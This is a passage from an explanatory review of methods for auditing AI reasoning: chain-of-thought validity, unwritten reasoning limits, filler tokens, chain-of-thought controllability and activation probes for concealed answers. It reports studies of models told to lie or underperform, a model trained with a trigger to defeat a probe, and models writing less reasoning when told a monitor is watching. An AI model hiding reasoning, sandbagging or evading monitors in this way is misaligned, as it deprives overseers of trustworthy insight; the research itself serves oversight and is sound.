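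Ordinary reasoning text is hard to check for this automatically. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems where software can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a solution adds the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands, the total is still right because both numbers are 21, but the software marks the step as invalid.

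Small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, were trained only on correct solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid derivation. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid derivations had no errors of format or arithmetic, so finding the mistake required comparing each step with the problem. Some of these correct answers were luck, since the arithmetic allows only 23 possible answers and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

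Other versions of the experiment suggest that written steps can help a model without making sense to a reader. One model was trained on solutions with the words scrambled in roughly the first fifth of each. It wrote scrambled openings too, and none of its derivations was valid, yet it solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean text and 17.7% for one that wrote no steps. Another model was trained on solutions that belonged to different problems. It wrote irrelevant steps and got 82% of the familiar problems right, but the model with no steps got 88%, so the irrelevant steps probably didn't help.

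These models are tiny, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to the largest ones. Still, derivations that were nearly always valid on familiar problems became unreliable on harder ones, so auditors have reason to check reasoning on problems as hard as the ones they care about. An invalid derivation also doesn't prove that reasoning was absent, because the model may have computed the right quantity in its activations and written down the wrong name for it.

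## How much reasoning a model can leave unwritten

Reasoning missing from a chain of thought is evidence that the model didn't do it only if the reasoning is too hard for the model to do without writing. Suppose a model answers that 391 is not prime, and its chain of thought contains no division. This is weak evidence of a guess, because a large model may be able to do eight small divisions in its activations. If the number had 30 digits, the missing division would be good evidence of a guess, since factoring the number would almost certainly require writing down intermediate results.

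Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that complex problems often require a model to write out its reasoning, even if simple ones don't. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it writes a token. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the model can continue from an intermediate result.

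An auditor can measure how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten by giving it problems like the one in question and not letting it write out its reasoning. If it solves 2% of them, it could have done the reasoning without writing at most about 2% of the time. An auditor who started with even odds between suppressed and absent reasoning should then put the probability of suppression at no more than about 2% after seeing a clean chain. If the model solves 90%, a clean chain might lower that probability only from 50% to 47%. The problems should ask for a number's factors rather than whether it is prime, because always answering "composite" would usually be right.

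The problems used to measure unwritten reasoning should also be about as hard as the missing step, which may be much easier than the whole task. A software project might take a person a week and require hundreds of pages of reasoning, but noticing that the project looks like a test takes seconds. Even a long chain of thought that never mentions testing is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't notice.

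### Timing models that cannot write

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured this limit for 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The project, run jointly by Redwood Research and other groups, used questions from 43 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

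The researchers also needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, they fitted a curve in which the success rate on a question is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ). Here *t* is the human time, *k* controls how steeply success falls as *t* increases, and *h* is the *time horizon*, the human time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

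GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Success falls gradually as questions get longer, so an auditor shouldn't treat the horizon as a cutoff. If *k* were 1, a model with a three-minute horizon would still solve 20% of twelve-minute questions and about 5% of hour-long ones.

The researchers also measured difficulty by having OpenAI's older o3-mini attempt each question eight times with written reasoning and counting the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens. This measure avoids the uncertain human times, but it leaves out every question that o3-mini failed all eight times.

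The time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say produced most of the gains since GPT-4. This shift was good for auditors because models were coming to depend more on text that people can read.

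The researchers think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like an evaluation, but probably not enough for complex long-term plotting. They measured what models could do without writing and don't claim that models hide reasoning in practice. Some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The estimate may be too low because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately, but it may also overstate reasoning somewhat because some questions test recall.

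AISI's December 2026 figures for competition mathematics were higher, at about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for the best earlier model. 凤凰网科技 notes that these figures estimate how hard the problems would be for a strong competition student, not how long the model took.

The two studies' figures, 3 minutes and 40 minutes, are on different scales, so they shouldn't be read together as a rise. AISI's scale is based on a strong competition student, who is much faster than most people, so the same problem would usually count for more minutes on Redwood's. But AISI's figure covers only competition mathematics, which models may be unusually good at, while Redwood's averages over many subjects. The first difference lowers AISI's figure relative to Redwood's and the second may raise it, and nobody can convert one scale to the other without testing the same model on both. Comparing results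 within AISI's own tests is sounder, and in those tests the increase was nearly sevenfold. At Redwood's doubling rate, an increase of that size would take almost three years.

Both methods depend on preventing written reasoning, but telling a model not to reason may not be enough. Singh, Le and colleagues gave this instruction to two small Qwen models in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. One wrote about 24 reasoning tokens on average. The other, which Alibaba had trained to reason at length, wrote about 575, so its "no reasoning" condition was not a real baseline.

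Discarding the answers that contain written reasoning can inflate the estimate of how much a model reasons without writing it down. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to count to 100 and then answer an arithmetic problem, it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded these, and accuracy on the rest was 91.7%, compared with 61.7% when the model answered without counting. Most of that 30-point gain could be because the remaining problems were easier, since the model was more likely to skip written reasoning on easy problems. With Opus 4.5, they avoided this by prefilling the start of the answer, which the interfaces for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 don't allow.

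### Tokens that carry no information

The horizons measure what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. Some models do better with *filler tokens* before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 that helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow its "N/A" rule. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with fixed filler sequences, including lists of animals.

The experiments used three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most of the models already got nearly all the counting problems right, so the comparison across models relied on the other two tasks. Each prompt included ten worked examples with the same filler between question and answer. The gains reached 13 percentage points but varied widely by model and task.

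| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With the numbers 1–100 | Multiplication, no filler | With the numbers 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Fixed filler gives a model more positions to work at but no more sequential steps, because the model doesn't feed any result back into its first layer. Filler should therefore help most with work that the model can split into parts and do in parallel. That makes it a poor substitute for written reasoning, and the gains were small compared with those from an ordinary chain of thought.

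To find out where the benefit arises, the researchers used *activation patching*, copying activations from one run of a model into another. On the counting task, animal names helped Qwen3-235B a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped it little. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and replaced the activations at those positions with ones from a run with animal names. Doing this at one of the first 30 or so layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. From layer 70 on, it made the model slightly worse. Patching a single position recovered almost nothing. Together, these results suggest that the useful signal starts in the early layers and is spread over the whole sequence.

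None of this shows that the model was working on the question while it read the animal names. Baherwani and colleagues warn that the early activations may only steer later computation, and that extra computation may not explain every gain. In one test with no worked examples in the prompt, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. The gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, so those positions could not have computed anything about the question.

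Filler can also disrupt the format of a model's answers. After ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right, but it got almost none right when the filler was animal names, because it wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

The evidence for real computation is better for Opus 4.5. Filler after the question raised its accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points, while the same filler before the question raised it by only 1.6. A model processes text in order, so it can't use tokens before the question to work on it. Question-specific computation would produce this pattern, although moving the question might also have some effect.

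An auditor's worry is that ordinary reasoning text might work as filler. A model could then write a sensible chain of thought about one matter while computing something else in its activations, and its horizon with immediate answers would understate how much reasoning it can leave unwritten. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test natural reasoning text as filler. They did try to train Qwen3-235B to make progress on a second question while it wrote about a first, but it never learned to. When they replaced its text about the first question with one random token, its accuracy on the second didn't fall. Training also didn't produce a lasting benefit from filler.

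### Answers that form before the text reaches them

A chain of thought can also contain a lot of reasoning that comes too late to affect the answer. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). According to Baherwani and colleagues' summary of the result, the final answer can be decoded from a model's activations far earlier in the chain than a monitor reading the text can detect it.

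If a model has settled on its answer by the second line, the remaining lines may play no part in producing it. A page of division would then give a false picture of how the model reached its answer, even if every division were correct. The model might have done the reasoning in its activations during the first few words, or it might have guessed and then written a justification.

Decoding an answer early doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a classifier reads "not prime" from the activations while the model is still writing out the division of 391 by 3. The model may already have found the factor 17, or it may be guessing "composite" because most odd numbers of that size are composite. Decoding the factor itself would be much more informative, since a general bias towards "composite" wouldn't produce 17.

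An early answer may also be provisional. If the number were 397, a model might lean towards "composite" at first and change its mind after the last division failed. To find out whether the later text matters, an auditor can stop the chain where the answer becomes decodable, make the model answer, and compare its accuracy over many questions with its accuracy when it finishes the chain. If the two are the same, the rest of the chain probably had little effect on the answers.

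### Why the limit is rising

OpenAI's November 2026 study, which linked unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, measured pretraining quality by *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

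A plausible reason for the link is that documents often give a result without its working, so a model predicts the token after "17 × 23 =" better if it can do the multiplication in one pass. Developers mainly try to lower perplexity in pretraining, so the ability to reason without writing improves without anyone aiming for it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and argues that every leading lab should publish its models' perplexities alongside their time horizons without a chain of thought. The evidence is largely a correlation across models, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so it's hard to say how much is due to perplexity itself. For predicting how much the next model can leave unwritten, that may not matter.

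Changes in architecture can also raise the limit. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a model that sends its activations through the same layers several times before producing each token, which lets it do more steps in a row without writing anything. If the reports are right, looping may explain part of Astra's jump in AISI's tests, and a trend fitted to older designs would not predict future models well.

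### Keeping named content out of the chain

A model might be able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, even when a task forces it to write one. Researchers test this ability, which OpenAI calls *controllability*, by giving a model instructions about its chain of thought and checking whether it follows them.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a suite of over 13,000 such tests. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, using only lowercase letters, or adding a given word to every sentence. Across 13 reasoning models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models had understood the instructions, since they often wrote in the chain that they were breaking them and then kept doing so.

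These percentages don't estimate how often a model could leave out an embarrassing consideration, because they pool several kinds of instruction. A model that can't write only in lowercase might still be able to avoid a word. OpenAI acknowledges that models control some features of their reasoning better than others. Avoiding a word is also easier than avoiding an idea, because the model can use a synonym that a reader would still understand.

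Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling them that someone was monitoring the chain increased their control slightly. OpenAI searched automatically for prompts that increased control, but prompts that worked for one type of instruction mostly failed on new types.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March study, the controllability of a small open model fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Both results can hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Given these results, an auditor can't infer a model's controllability from how much reinforcement learning it has had.

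The results were less reassuring by December, when recent models in AISI's tests had more of this control than older ones, though they still struggled in very long reasoning. This difficulty would be expected if slips are roughly independent. A model with a 5% chance of a slip in every thousand words would have a 90% chance of writing 2,000 words without one, but only a 21% chance of writing 30,000. A clean chain is therefore better evidence when the task needed a lot of writing and the content in question would have been relevant throughout.

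AISI's result comes from models that were explicitly told to omit something. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Models that omit a topic when told to may have no tendency to omit it otherwise, so the test measures only their ability to do so.

Models also seem to adjust their written reasoning to their audience. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in one test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An auditor should therefore not announce the audit in the prompt, and should check whether the chains of thought are about as long as those from ordinary use.

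OpenAI said in March that it would report controllability for its new models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on controllability and an outside evaluation of monitorability by AISI. Such figures help an auditor only if they apply to the exact model under audit, since a single release can raise the limit on unwritten reasoning severalfold.

AISI had expected much of this. Its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could get worse. They judged that the chain of thought was the most informative signal available but was under significant pressure. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become dominant. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some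 of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

*Loss of Oversight* describes methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backup, but not yet mature enough to make up for any information the chain of thought stops providing. Classifiers that read activations are the simplest and most mature of these methods, and some developers have started using them in their products.

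## Looking for an unexpressed answer in internal states

To find out whether a model had worked out that 391 is composite when it answered "No", an auditor could train a probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations for other numbers, then apply it to the activations for 391. Unlike a follow-up question, the probe can use evidence from the run that produced the answer.

A probe may also only repeat what the model's logits already show, or respond to the wording of the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) separate these possibilities in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* using a small model whose answers carry no information.

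### A model that always answers YES

The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid, and the other 600 each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right 50% of the time. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

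The software picks between YES and NO by comparing their logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final activations, *h*. The *logit margin* is the difference between the two:

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = *u* · *h*

Here *u* is the list of weights for YES minus the list of weights for NO. If the software must choose between the two words and picks the one with the higher logit, it answers YES when the margin *m* is positive and NO when *m* is negative. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of *m*, not its size.

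Villuri and colleagues calculated the *AUC* (area under the curve) of the margins to find out whether their size was informative. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5, 4 and 2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.5 and 1. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES each time, but the valid conclusion has the higher margin in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. The real margins had an AUC of 0.89.

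The probe did better still, with an AUC of 0.96 and 89.8% of the conclusions classified correctly. It multiplied each activation in one layer by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability that the conclusion was valid. The 1,200 conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on each structure after training it on the other 29, and they chose the layer using only the training structures.

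### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the two AUCs can suggest why.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| The output direction misses the verdict | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Nothing is detectable | Low | Low | Neither of these |

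The "output direction", *u*, is the combination of activations that determines whether the model answers YES or NO. A model could represent validity in another combination, which a probe can find but the margin doesn't reflect.

In the logic test, the main fault was the threshold. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and every margin was positive. In the example with five conclusions, moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would change three of the five YES answers to NO, making four of the five answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold and, as before, tested it only on structures they hadn't used to fit it. The fitted threshold averaged 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well, but only because half of the conclusions were valid.

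Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly the same. So few-shot prompting can elicit an existing ability just by moving a threshold. The margins from the original run also show that the model was already distinguishing valid from invalid conclusions, at least in part. The improved answers alone would not be enough to show this.

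Extended written reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because it added computation.

A fitted threshold is specific to its prompt. When the researchers applied it to a different phrasing, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on how far the new phrasing had shifted the margins. Changing the answer labels could also reverse the ranking. When the permitted answers were "A" and "B", the margin of the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, which is an almost perfect reversal. So the model had the verdict but attached it to the wrong letter, and no threshold could correct that.

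The second task used mazes in which an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves. The candidate answer gives a final position for the ant. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not show whether the answer was correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was almost no sign of an unexpressed answer. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70.

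The short paths come closest to showing a hidden verdict that the output direction misses, but the signal is partial, since the probe ranked 30% of pairs in the wrong order. The long paths are a useful check on the method, because a probe that found a hidden verdict in every case would be uninformative.

### How much the logits already show

In the logic test, the margin, which required no training, achieved 83% of the probe's advantage over chance. The probe could add even less with larger models.

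| Model | Accuracy of its answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's accuracy is lower than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margins gave 94.2% accuracy.

An auditor who could see the logits but not the weights could therefore have recovered most of the hidden verdict. Giving the model worked examples in an ordinary chat window would have been enough to recover much of it. Before concluding that a probe has found something hidden, an auditor should calculate the margin and count only what the probe adds.

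These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters giving one-word answers to artificial problems in English. A margin is easy to define when the answer has to be YES or NO, but a reason left out of a long answer could take many forms, and no single pair of logits would reveal it.

Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. The 0.6B model already had a misplaced threshold after pretraining, before any conversational training. A model that deliberately conceals its answers might leave less evidence in its logits.

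*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) examines models that did conceal answers. Its method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. With a language model, the question might be which of 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides 391.

Dingeto starts with questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each question, he subtracts the average activations at the wrong options from the activations at the right option. He then averages these differences to get a direction, *w*. On a new question, he scores each option by the dot product of its activations with *w*, and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

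He then instructed eight models to give false answers. The method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing. It also recovered 93% and 90% of the concealed answers from two models that other researchers had trained to underperform.

Dingeto found that activations add most to output-based evidence when a model gives its false answers confidently. Both of those models gave wrong answers with low confidence, which is visible in the output probabilities. In distinguishing concealment from ignorance, the internal method had an AUC of 0.89 on the first model and 0.85 on the second, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for the output-based method. Combining the two methods gave 0.93 and 0.90. On a model that Dingeto trained himself, the internal method had a clearer lead, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.65.

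### Measuring hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues' classifier recognised correct answers that models never produced in 1,000 attempts. They also proposed a general way to measure knowledge that a model fails to express. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. *K* is the fraction of these pairs in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if *K* is clearly higher for a score based on activations than for any score based on output probabilities.

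One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, which makes the question harder. Two of the six candidate answers were correct and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to write the correct answer than the wrong one in three pairs. When asked whether each answer was correct, the model was more likely to reply "True" for the correct one in five pairs. A probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

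Across all the questions and models tested, *K* was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

This gap is much larger than in the logic test, and a misplaced threshold can't explain it. *K* compares answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. The tasks differ, and recalling an obscure fact may leave more in the activations than judging a conclusion already in the prompt. But the comparison also favours the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to questions of the same four kinds, whereas the output-based scores had no training. They also tried only three of the many possible output-based scores. The 40% may therefore overstate how much an auditor with logits could not recover.

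The measure is also weak evidence about any particular answer. The probe scores an answer that the researchers supplied, so it may detect that Gemma recognises "Volvo Buses" even if Gemma did not consider that answer when it responded "BMW". In the logic test, the activations and margins came from the same run that produced the YES answer, so they are better evidence of suppressed reasoning, though they don't establish whether the model used the information.

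### Controls for a probe

A probe with a high AUC may have learned something other than what its user intended. In the logic test, Villuri and colleagues trained another probe on activations from runs in which the model was given only the conclusion. Its AUC was still 0.82, although it's impossible to judge whether a conclusion follows without the premises. Negating a sentence often makes it less plausible, and the probe could detect that.

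Plausibility was little help when the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles. In these cases, the probe without premises fell to 0.59, while the probe with premises stayed at 0.92. So the model did compare conclusions with premises, but the overall figure of 0.96 overstates how much of the signal came from that comparison.

An auditor also needs a baseline that uses only the visible text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For Qwen3-4B under strict marking, the text features had an AUC of 0.95 and the probe 0.82. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without inspecting internal states.

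The text baseline has to be strong, because a weak one makes the probe look better than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether the correctness of an eventual answer can be predicted from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a reply, before any answer appears. A probe achieved an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word counts. But in comparisons across questions, predictions from activations didn't beat every method that used the same text.

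Another useful baseline is a probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from before it answered. Probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on its own. The models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which questions were hard for all of them. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

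A bad data split can also make a probe appear to work when it doesn't. If versions of the same argument appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may identify the argument without detecting the model's verdict. To prevent this, Villuri and colleagues held out whole logical structures. For arithmetic, an auditor might train the probe on numbers whose smallest factor is 7, 11 or 13 and test it on those whose smallest factor is 17.

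Errors in the labels can also make a probe's results misleading. When Villuri and colleagues labelled written conclusions by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did when two stronger models judged them strictly. Keyword labels depend partly on the style of the text, so a probe that detects style can appear to detect correctness, even on new structures. The logic test avoided this problem because the researchers constructed each conclusion to be valid or invalid.

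Even accurate labels may not describe what the probe has learned. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models questions about mathematics and films, then asked them whether their answers were correct. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe could be tracking either the truth or the model's judgement of its answer. To separate the two, Lu compared wrong answers that a model endorsed, such as 14 × 14 = 197, with right answers that it rejected.

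Probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed higher. In all eight tests where Lu applied a direction learned on one subject to the other, the direction followed the model's opinion. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which it judged its answers confidently, so these tests don't show how often the model's opinion conflicts with the right answer in ordinary use.

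The model's opinion may be exactly what an audit of reasoning needs. A model that wrongly concluded that 391 is prime and then hid this has still suppressed reasoning. But the auditor shouldn't report the probe's result as knowledge of the truth, and may be able to get the same opinion by asking the model, as Lu did.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that probes predict a model's decisions better than they predict whether its answers are correct. Compared with the text of the prompt alone, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points and predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. A refusal is the model's own decision, so something in its activations must produce it, but a model needn't represent whether its answer is correct.

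A probe with access to a model's output may just read that output. In one of Dingeto's tests with two options, a probe appeared to recover the hidden answer with a score of 0.985, but it had learned to read the model's output and choose the other option. When he trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on false ones, its score fell to chance. His method with several options passed the same test.

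### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

Villuri and colleagues cautiously define their third diagnosis as the absence of any further verdict that a linear probe can detect. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose one activation is 1 when the first of two numbers is odd and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the second number. The sum of the two numbers is odd when exactly one activation is 1. No weighted sum of these two activations can separate the odd sums from the even ones, even though the activations together determine which sums are odd.

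A probe can also miss a concealed answer because it reads the wrong layer. In Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto recovered 85% of concealed answers at layer 24, but in the earliest and latest layers his method did no better than it did on questions the model couldn't answer. An auditor who checked only the last few layers would have found no evidence of concealment.

A probe's results also depend on how it processes activations. In the newer Gemma 3, a few activations are so large that they obscure the rest. Dingeto's method recovered 39% of concealed answers from the raw activations and 74% after rescaling.

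Probes can also fail because they target the wrong distinction. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that some false answers have activations that largely overlap with those of true ones, so standard detectors miss them. They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A truth probe that finds no difference between two answers may therefore miss the process that produced them.

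Dingeto's experiments with *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge, show how a negative result can be useful. After one such method, recognition of correct answers about hazardous subjects fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. Because he had the model from before unlearning, he could show that the probe had worked on it and that something had changed. Without that earlier model, he couldn't have told erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because the probe detects neither. Further training can bring back some supposedly erased knowledge.

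As with questioning, a negative result is stronger evidence that the answer is absent if the method usually finds answers that are present. An auditor should therefore first test the probe on cases where the model certainly has the answer.

### Forbidden concepts and control over activations

A model told not to mention something has to process the instruction, so the forbidden concept may be present in its internal states. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested this with 17 concepts in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. In one test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. They compared this prompt with versions that left out the instruction, told the model to include the bear, or told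 it to avoid either flowers or "a large white mammal living in arctic regions".

The forbidden words never appeared in the output, but probes could still detect the concepts. Probe scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade the concept, and much lower when it didn't mention the concept. The same ordering appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the instruction described the concept without naming it.

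This is good evidence that information about the bear was present, but weaker evidence that the model was thinking about bears while it described the ice. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, the largest difference for the direct instruction was in the first layer, which is what a probe would show if it had merely detected the words "white bear" in the prompt. At the last token alone, the effect peaked in the third layer and then faded. Even an instruction that avoids the name describes the animal. The outputs were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concepts with the instruction than without it, and Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational.

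Detecting some of the effect may not require a probe. *Don’t Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that telling a model not to mention something can make the forbidden word more probable, which an auditor with access to the model's logits could check.

Measuring internal states only during the reply gives different results. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Other researchers have since repeated this on 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. While copying the sentence, the models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words if told to think about it, but close to the level of unrelated words, though often slightly above, if told not to. Both prompts contained the word, so naming something in a prompt isn't enough to keep it strongly active throughout the reply.

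These results also show that models have some control over their activations, which could be a problem if they used it to evade probes. The researchers who tested the open models checked whether Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B could do this. They told the models to fail questions about hazardous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 74% to 22%. They then applied a deception probe. Telling the models that someone was reading their activations and that they should keep the probe's score as low as possible didn't lower the score by more than chance variation. The test used only 100 hazardous questions and two models, but it suggests that being able to think about a word on request doesn't give a model control over everything a probe reads.

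Training is a more serious threat. Dingeto trained a model both to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present and to remove the difference in activations that his method uses. The method then did no better on concealed answers than on questions the model couldn't answer, even after he refitted it to the new model. With the trigger, the model still answered 71% of questions correctly. An auditor who gets a negative result should therefore find out whether the developer used a probe's score in training, since that may have removed the signal the probe detects.

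## Translating internal states into words and testing their effect

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so one trained on the factor 17 reveals nothing about any other reason a model had for answering "No". Some newer tools describe an activation in English, so the auditor doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. But the descriptions often contain mistakes, and even an accurate one doesn't show that the model used the information. To test that, an auditor has to change something in the run and see whether the answer changes.

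### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Anthropic published one of these tools, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes a single activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

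Nobody knows what the correct description of an activation would be, so the training scores a description by how well the reconstructor does with it. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, the loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce this error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and gradients can't pass through that choice. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

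The researchers report the results as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

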